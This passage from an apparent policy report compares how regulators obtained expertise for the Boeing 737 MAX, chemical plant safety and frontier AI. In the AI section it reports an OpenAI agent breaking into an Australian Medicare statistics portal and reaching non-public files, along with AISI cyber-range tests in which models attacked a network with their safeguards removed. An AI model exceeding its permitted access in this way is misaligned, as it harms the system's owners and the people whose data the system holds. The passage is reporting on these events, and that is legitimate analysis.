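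In its 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that the crews had not responded as Boeing assumed. The NTSB pointed out that the faulty sensor had also set off several other warnings, and that FAA guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to allow for this. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft, but only after a third pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do.

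### What the FAA was told

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines the FAA's decisions. The international review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The report and the House investigation together show how information about MCAS reached some parts of the FAA but not others.

| Date | Event | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
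| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond | Boeing never passed on the result |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system | The FAA knew that MCAS existed but did not study it closely |
| 30 March 2016, 8:00 am | Boeing managers approve the stronger version | Flight-test staff learned of the wider range; certification engineers did not |
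| 30 March 2016, 11:16 am | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The official who agreed did not know about the redesign |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | The FAA lets Boeing approve two safety analyses that cover MCAS | The FAA had originally kept both for itself |

In the minutes of the 2013 meeting, a Boeing employee explained the wording by writing that if the company emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". A Boeing representative acting for the FAA approved the plan.

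Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly identified the system by name and called it new, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during test flights. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed the existence of MCAS, but criticised the company's description of it. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year.

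The FAA also failed to share information internally. Its flight-test staff knew about the changes, but the engineers certifying the aircraft did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

### Missing expertise or missing information?

Before the first crash, the FAA mainly lacked information rather than expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special study of it. That study would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the pilots' main control over the nose.

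But the review team also found gaps in expertise. The FAA had very few certification specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although the whole safety assessment depended on a claim about human behaviour. Some engineers in the Boeing office had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The office also had too few people, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

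These shortages made the lack of information worse. An engineer with time to follow the project might have asked how MCAS had changed since 2013, and an expert in human factors might have asked for the simulator results. By 2016 the FAA relied on Boeing both to judge the design and to tell it which judgements needed review.

More information would not necessarily have been enough. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA relied on a directive reminding pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second MAX crashed three months later.

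The detailed rules did not make up for this either. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. A draft FAA review also found no breach of the rules, although Boeing had not supplied all the current documents. Part of the problem was the rule for modified designs, which lets a manufacturer meet older standards for the parts it has not changed. The international team thought this rule worked for single changes but not for the combined effect of many. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

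### The 2020 law and Boeing's certificates

In November 2020 the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that during the recertification Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

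Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but dealt with several of the failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on them.
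- Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new representative that a manufacturer selects. Representatives may speak to the FAA directly, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

The first provision is a detailed rule about information, which leaves less to the manufacturer's judgment of what the FAA needs to know. The Act also authorised money to hire engineers and human-factors experts, and required large manufacturers to run safety management systems. The FAA turned that requirement into a management-based rule in 2024 and gave companies until May 2027 to comply.

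The FAA separately took back some of Boeing's authority over individual aircraft. In November 2019 it began issuing every airworthiness certificate for new MAXs itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 after finding production defects. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled four bolts. An FAA inspector had signed that aircraft's certificate. By then the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts belonged, so it made little difference who did the final check.

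The FAA responded by limiting production and putting more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it returned part of Boeing's authority to issue certificates, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. It said this would free inspectors to watch the aircraft being built. The FAA also renewed Boeing's broader authorisation for three years from June 2025. Two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation OIG made in 2021 are still open, including one to update the rule for modified designs.

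### Is delegation unavoidable?

The FAA argues that it could not do the work alone. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their products better than any government employee could, and most other countries' regulators also delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator supervises it properly.

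The FAA also points to its safety record. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while making more than 10 million flights a year. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole works, but weaker evidence about delegation, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed. The record also excludes the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had certified.

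Critics reply that a company's employees cannot be independent of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of its representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency was giving up the "second set of eyes" its engineers provided. They objected to relying on later audits, which they thought would probably miss unsafe features. The inspector general had already found that FAA oversight often picked up paperwork errors instead of serious hazards.

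The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. As at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1956, the regulator had expert advice and did not follow it, so more experts would not have solved the problem.

The FAA is right that some delegation is unavoidable, but that does not justify how much it delegated on the MAX. In 2013 it planned to keep 59 of the 87 certification plans, so it evidently thought it could handle far more than the 12 it eventually kept. It delegated the MCAS safety analyses just as the system became more dangerous. A regulator that delegates most of its findings needs a reliable way to take a finding back when the design changes, and enough skilled staff to recognize when it should.

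### Small aircraft: goals in the law, details from industry

While the FAA was certifying the MAX under detailed standards, it was also rewriting the rules for small aircraft. Manufacturers had complained that the old rules made new designs expensive and kept out better safety equipment. Congress ordered a change in 2013, and the new standards took effect on 30 August 2017. They cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds or less.

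The rule on stall warnings shows the difference. The old version required the warning to begin at least 5 knots above the aircraft's stall speed. The new version requires a clear warning with "sufficient margin to prevent inadvertent stalling". The FAA calls the new standards performance-based, but this one is closer to a general principle because it contains no number.

A committee of ASTM International, a private standards organisation, now sets the numbers in technical standards for meeting the new rules, and the FAA decides whether to accept those standards. A manufacturer can follow an accepted standard or propose its own method. As with offshore drilling, industry experts supply much of the detail, but here their standards are not compulsory, and FAA staff take part in the committee.

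The FAA can change an accepted method without rewriting the law, which helps when companies want to try electric motors or new flight controls. However, its engineers must be able to tell whether an unfamiliar method gives "sufficient margin", whereas almost anyone could check for 5 knots. The federal government had been regulating aircraft for about 90 years when the rules became less detailed, so here too the change came after regulators had gained experience. The effect on safety is hard to measure because the standards apply to new designs and most small aircraft in use are decades old.

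## Chemical plants: companies write their own safety plans

Oil refineries, drug factories and wastewater works all handle dangerous chemicals but have little equipment in common. Private companies developed most of the industry's processes and often keep the details secret. American regulators require each company to analyse its own hazards and write its own safety procedures. The hypothesis predicts this management-based approach for an industry with private origins.

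Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that a management-based rule makes most sense where companies' technology varies or changes too much for a detailed rule and results are too hard to measure for a performance-based one. These conditions may explain why chemical companies write their own safety plans better than the fact that private companies developed the technology. The American process safety rule covers more than 25,000 sites, and no simple test can show that a site is handling its chemicals safely. Private companies also developed airliners, but they build many copies of each design, which made detailed rules more practical.

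### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The company had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which broke and released a cloud of flammable vapour. Nobody on the staff had the engineering training to design the pipe properly. Two years later a reaction overheated at a plant near Seveso in northern Italy, and a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, spread over nearby towns.

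The European Community responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, which member countries had to put into national law. It required companies with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to identify their major hazards and show the authorities that they had taken suitable precautions. A second version in 1996 added a requirement for safety management systems. Under the current version, adopted in 2012, every site covered must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and those with the largest quantities must also submit a safety report.

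In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. The U.S. Congress responded the following year by ordering two new rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted its process safety rule in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its risk management rule in 1996 to protect people living nearby. Both rules remain in force, although EPA has proposed cutting back its own.

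The two rules overlap enough that a company can meet both with one safety system. Both rules list what the company's procedures must cover, such as starting up and emergency shutdown, but leave the company to work out the highest safe temperature for its own process. EPA also requires companies to submit a plan that includes their accident history and worst-case scenarios. Neither agency has to approve a company's plan before the plant operates, whereas the British offshore regulator must accept a platform's safety case.

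Officials still need detailed knowledge to decide which sites to cover, because the American rules apply only to listed chemicals above set quantities. If officials leave a chemical off the list, a company may have no legal duty to write a plan for it. In May 2026 a tank overheated at an aerospace factory in Garden Grove, California. It held about 6,000 to 7,000 gallons of methyl methacrylate, a chemical used to make plastics, according to PBS News' *There's no longer a risk of explosion* (2026). CalMatters (2026) reports that the emergency forced 50,000 people from their homes, yet California's toughest accident-prevention rules do not cover that chemical.

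### One hazard, from analysis to audit

The core of the OSHA rule is the process hazard analysis, in which a team works through what could go wrong in a process. The team must include someone who has worked on the process and someone who knows the method of analysis. In one common method, the team takes each part of the plant in turn and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much heat or too little stirring.

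Suppose a company mixes two liquids in a tank at 60 degrees Celsius, and they give off heat as they react. A stirrer keeps them mixed, and water at 20 degrees flows around the tank to cool it. The heat from the reaction doubles with every 10-degree rise, but the cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and the water. If the stirrer stops, the cooling falls by half. The table gives invented figures in kilowatts.

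| Temperature of the tank | Heat from the reaction | Cooling with the stirrer on | Cooling with the stirrer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 70°C | 200 | 250 | 125 |
| 80°C | 400 | 300 | 150 |

While the stirrer is running, the cooling can bring the tank back from 70 degrees but not from 80. If the stirrer stops, the cooling can only just remove the heat the reaction produces at 60 degrees. Any further rise makes the reaction produce more heat than the water can remove, so the temperature keeps rising. This runaway reaction could build enough pressure to burst the tank.

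The team records two possible causes, a power cut and a fault in the control software. It then lists the existing safeguards. An alarm sounds at 80 degrees, and a rupture disc is designed to break under high pressure and release the contents into a catch tank. According to the figures, the alarm would sound too late. The team therefore recommends backup power for the stirrer and an automatic cut-off that stops adding chemicals if the stirrer fails.

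The company must then act on the recommendation, record what it did, update its operating instructions and train its staff. At least every three years it must audit its compliance with the rule, which should reveal whether anyone fitted the cut-off and has tested it since. A team must review the hazard analysis at least every five years. If the company wants a larger tank in the meantime, it must first consider the effect on safety. For example, doubling every dimension of the tank would multiply its contents by eight but its cooling surface by only four.

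### What an inspector can check

An inspector with no training in chemistry can check much of this from the records, which should show who was on the team, whether the company installed the cut-off and when it was last tested. But it takes a chemical engineer to see that an alarm set at 80 degrees would sound too late, that the rupture disc is too small or that the team has missed a third way for the stirrer to fail.

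Food regulators had this problem when they introduced similar rules for meat and poultry plants in the late 1990s. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department already had inspectors at these plants all the time, but they could judge only whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

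A skilled inspector can also lack information that the company has. Dupré, Etienne and Le Coze (2007), in *The regulator-regulatee interaction*, studied a French chemical plant where a stirrer stopped twice, once because of a power cut and once because of a software fault. Both times the reaction ran away, the rupture disc burst and the catch tank held the contents. The company recorded these as internal technical incidents and did not tell the regulator. Nobody at the company questioned the overall design, because the later safeguards had worked.

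The plant had gone 22 years without an accident, and the inspectors trusted it. They were engineers, but they often changed jobs within the inspectorate and had less experience than the company's specialists. At times they summarised the company's hazard studies instead of assessing them critically. They usually told the company in advance what they would inspect, so it could prepare that part of the plant. In 2001, however, they rejected an outside expert's study because they could not find out what data it had used.

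### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and faulty instruments did not alert them. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a chimney open to the air, spilled out and formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

OSHA's process safety rule covered this unit. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), found that BP's hazard analysis had missed that overfilling the tower could send liquid out of the drum. As a result, BP did not identify the tower's level instruments as critical or prioritize maintaining them.

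OSHA meant to enforce the rule mainly through planned, comprehensive inspections lasting weeks or months. Between 1995 and March 2005 it made nine of them, none at a refinery. States that run their own safety programmes made another 48, including six at refineries. The industries OSHA had selected for these inspections had about 2,800 plants, so at the combined rate the average plant would have had one about every 500 years. OSHA also made 77 unplanned inspections after accidents, complaints or referrals, but these were usually shorter and narrower.

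An OSHA official in Houston told investigators that the country had only one fully trained and experienced process safety team, of three or four inspectors. A few other inspectors were qualified. The CSB compared OSHA with two regulators that inspected more often.

| Regulator | Staff for this work | Planned inspections |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | One full team of 3 or 4, plus a few other qualified inspectors | 9 in just over ten years |
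| Contra Costa County, California | 5 engineers | Each of 48 sites every three years |
| British Health and Safety Executive | 105 inspectors, mostly engineers and scientists | Every site at least every five years, and each of nine refineries every year |

A British refinery inspection took 80 to 150 days, and the team included specialists in mechanical engineering, electrical systems and human factors. Britain had fewer sites to cover, but the difference in expertise is still large.

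OSHA also relied heavily on injury rates when choosing where to inspect. These rates mostly reflect common accidents, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The injury rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average, even though several workers had died there the year before.

In the 20 years before the explosion, at least ten workers died at the refinery, and OSHA collected only $77,860 in penalties there. After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP over $21 million. Many of the violations concerned the process safety rule, so a thorough inspection earlier would probably have found some of them.

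A better inspection might not have prevented the disaster. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, over a similar drum but withdrew the citation in a settlement. BP's managers also kept cutting the budget despite warnings of serious safety problems. More inspectors could have put pressure on them, but Britain's stricter system had not prevented serious accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland.

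The OSHA rule required BP to consider safety before changing its equipment, chemicals or procedures, but not before cutting its budget or reorganising its staff. CSB recommended that OSHA extend the rule to cover those changes and train more inspectors. OSHA's head promised more than 100 refinery inspections in 2007, according to EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report*. By the time of a later summary, CSB had closed all but one of its 26 recommendations from the disaster, and the one still open was addressed to OSHA.

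### Do company-written plans work?

A company's reasons to plan differ from its reasons to act on the plan. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. Planning is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the company to make at a cost of $2 million. The average value of planning falls to minus $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), so the company is better off not planning.

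A regulator that enforces plans without requiring thorough planning can therefore discourage companies from looking for hazards. The chemical safety rules require both planning and action. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires only planning, on the theory that companies will find changes that save them money. In one survey, about 80 percent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the changes they had identified. The state's companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 percent between 1990 and 1999. But toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable programme.

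The economist Lori Bennear tested these pollution-planning laws more rigorously in a 2007 study. Bennear used records from about 31,000 factories to compare plants in the fourteen states that had adopted such laws with plants elsewhere. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 percent, but the effect lasted only about six years. Perhaps companies made the cheapest improvements first and then treated planning as paperwork.

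This is good evidence that compulsory planning can change what companies do, but the result may not apply to preventing disasters. A company that wastes less of a chemical saves money every year and can measure its progress, but if it prevents an explosion, it sees nothing happen and may conclude that it has spent too much on safety.

The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the OSHA and EPA rules improved safety practices. They also cite a 40 percent fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But the OSHA rule took effect halfway through that period and the EPA rule near the end, and there was no comparison group of similar plants that the rules didn't cover.

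Even a good comparison could not easily show whether one type of rule prevents more of the rarest accidents than another. If an industry has a random disaster once every 10 years on average and a new rule halves the rate, the chance of going 20 years without one rises only from 14 percent to 37 percent. The 18 years without a disaster after Britain introduced offshore safety cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. The National Academies' 2018 report on high-hazard industries recognised this difficulty.

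Regulators can count small leaks and near misses instead, because these are more common than disasters. But the regulator never heard about the two runaway reactions at the French plant, and the low injury rate at Texas City made the site look safer than it was. Such measures are useful only if companies report honestly and the minor events have the same causes as the disasters.

### EPA's 2026 proposal

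The shortage of evidence matters in the current dispute over EPA's risk management rule. The agency added requirements in 2017, repealed several major ones in 2019 and expanded the rule again in 2024. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting back the 2024 changes. The law firm Spencer Fane said in its August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), that it expected a final rule later that year.

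The 2024 version requires plants that have reported accidents to hire outside auditors. According to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, EPA would either abolish these audits or require them only after two accidents in five years. It would also stop requiring existing plants to study safer technologies. The Office of Management and Budget lists estimated savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year.

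EPA supports the proposal by pointing out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 changes, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This 45 percent drop is some evidence that safety was already improving, but it does not show that the older rule caused the improvement or that the risk of a disaster fell as much.

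EPA also wants to remove burdensome requirements unless specific data show that they reduce accidental releases. This test is reasonable for requirements aimed at ordinary leaks, which happen often enough to count. Disasters are so rare that few requirements aimed at preventing them could pass, even if they were useful. The outside audits have a more practical justification, because they bring extra expertise to plants that have already had an accident. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that this gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

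## Frontier AI: who has the expertise

Private companies built today's frontier AI models, and no government has announced one as strong. Governments paid for much of the early science, but mostly through grants to universities, and many of the researchers later moved to companies. Public bodies have since hired some of them. A British government institute can now test how well unreleased models hack into networks. Governments also have decades of expertise in nuclear weapons and cryptography. But governments still learn most of what happens inside AI companies from the companies themselves.

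### From universities to companies

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. It was allowed five guesses per picture and missed the right answer about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

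Google bought the three researchers' start-up the following year and DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

Universities could afford two graphics cards but not the thousands of specialised chips that later AI models needed. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

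Governments are also far behind in computing power. Britain's most powerful public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 AI chips, which many research groups share. That year Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis, roughly 37 times as many.

The companies also keep the training records. A finished model consists of billions of numbers, and engineers cannot predict its behaviour directly from them. They learn how it behaves from failed training runs, earlier versions and internal tests. An outside expert who has only the finished model lacks much of this information, as the FAA did when Boeing did not pass on its simulator results.

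The people who know most about a new AI model are usually employees of the company that made it. Many safety researchers work at AI companies because the models are there. Universities and non-profits also do safety research, but usually on smaller models or on ones already open to the public. In the 1970s, by contrast, critics of the Atomic Energy Commission could find experts on emergency cooling at Oak Ridge, a government-owned laboratory.

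### What companies find out first

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

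These figures matter to governments because AI that speeds up AI research could make rules go out of date sooner. But the percentages are hard to interpret without the task records, which OpenAI has. The company's researchers gave agents a different mix of tasks in October than in March. Suppose agents complete 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones in both months. If the share of easy tasks rose from 5 percent to 43 percent, the overall success rate would still rise from 23 percent to about 46 percent. Better models probably explain part of the real increase, but an outsider cannot tell how much.

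Information about AI companies also goes out of date quickly. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Emberson estimates, in an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that this spending has recently doubled about every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). At that rate, a regulator with figures three months old would underestimate it by a factor of about eight.

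Even an expert evaluator with unusually good access may be unable to publish what it finds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests.

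METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

METR used its access to question Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

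### The British, American and European bodies

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body for advanced AI, but only the EU's is a regulator. The table shows legal powers as of late 2026 and figures for staff, budget and pay from 2024 or 2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of** | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology | European Commission |
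| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | A few dozen at most | More than 125, in all roles |
| **Budget** | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in 2024 | About €46.5 million to start with |
| **Pay** | Up to about £145,000 a year | Ordinary federal ceiling of $195,200 a year | From about €4,000 a month on specialist contracts, before allowances |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it by law |
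| **Regulator?** | No | No | Yes |

The British institute, known as AISI, has the most testing experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. The government's announcement of that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), calls its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. AISI gained much of its expertise by hiring from AI companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI.

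Like IRSN, the former French nuclear institute, AISI keeps technical experts apart from the officials who make decisions. But IRSN advised a regulator that could shut down a reactor, while AISI has no such regulator to advise and cannot itself compel a company to supply a model or delay a release.

The American centre, CAISI, began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test major new models before release. Its 2024 budget would have paid for about 40 people at $250,000 each if it spent nothing on computing. CAISI has access to more expertise than its budget suggests because it can call on specialists elsewhere in the federal government, including at the national laboratories.

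The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, including the power to demand access to a model, but it has less testing experience than AISI. Its staff includes lawyers and policy officials as well as engineers, and their work covers much more than frontier AI. The Office may need contractors to test models, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

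All three bodies struggle to recruit experts, as American offshore regulators did, because companies pay far more. In 2025 Anthropic advertised some research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000 a year, not counting any shares in the company. AISI's highest advertised salary was about a third of the top of that range. Some experts accept lower pay to work in public service or to see several companies' models, but a government cannot count on finding enough of them.

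### A test that lasted one attempt

AISI demonstrated its technical expertise in December 2026, when it published results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. AISI had put a weak point in its earlier ranges for models to find, but not in this one.

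| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of ability. If the true success rate were below 78 percent, a model would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5 percent of the time. But the conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do against a well-built network, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user could get them to do it.

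OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical", the level it uses for extreme cyber capability, and AISI's results supported that rating. This gave the public an independent check on the company's judgement of its own product. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model later that month, and AISI could not have stopped the launch.

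AISI's experts still underestimated the models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If a regulator had made this range the most demanding test in a detailed rule, the rule would have needed a harder test as soon as the first results arrived.

### Nuclear secrets

The government has the expertise on nuclear weapons, and AI companies have to ask it for help. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear warheads, knows what information would help somebody build a bomb. Much of this knowledge is secret, and an AI company could not safely work it out alone because it might produce the information it wanted to keep from users.

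Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in 2024 and then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs it could share, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the company did not have to show officials its users' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 percent of the weapons questions in a set of artificial conversations, with no false alarms.

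A test of this kind cannot show that false alarms will be rare in practice. If it included 150 harmless conversations and the classifier got all of them right, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, or 20,000 in every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic found that the classifier flagged some harmless conversations once it was in use, including ones about current events in the Middle East.

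Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a different objection in Wired. She argued that if a model has never learned secret nuclear information, its failure to give dangerous answers does not show that the NNSA asked the right questions. Even so, Anthropic needed the agency's help to draw up a reliable list of warning signs, and only Anthropic could put the classifier into Claude.

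### Weaknesses in encryption

Governments have long been expert in cryptography too. By 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ had secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academic researchers discovered the same ideas independently and began publishing them in 1976. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

In 2026, AI companies brought a discovery to the government. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies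 plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because the NSA has to protect military and intelligence secrets that must stay safe for decades.

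A government without its own cryptographers would have had to rely on the companies to judge how serious the weaknesses were. Even with its expertise, the NSA still depended on the companies for the initial information. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check the claim.

### The Medicare portal

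On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website holding statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days later (both dates are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two weeks after that.

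*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Albanese also said nobody believed it had accessed personal information "at this stage".

The Australian government could not have worked out what had happened just by having more expertise in AI. A good security team at Services Australia might have noticed an intruder in its own records, but it would probably have needed OpenAI to explain that the intruder was an AI agent and what task it was trying to complete. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government as well. Legal duties to report incidents could make companies report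 sooner, but officials also need a system for acting on those reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

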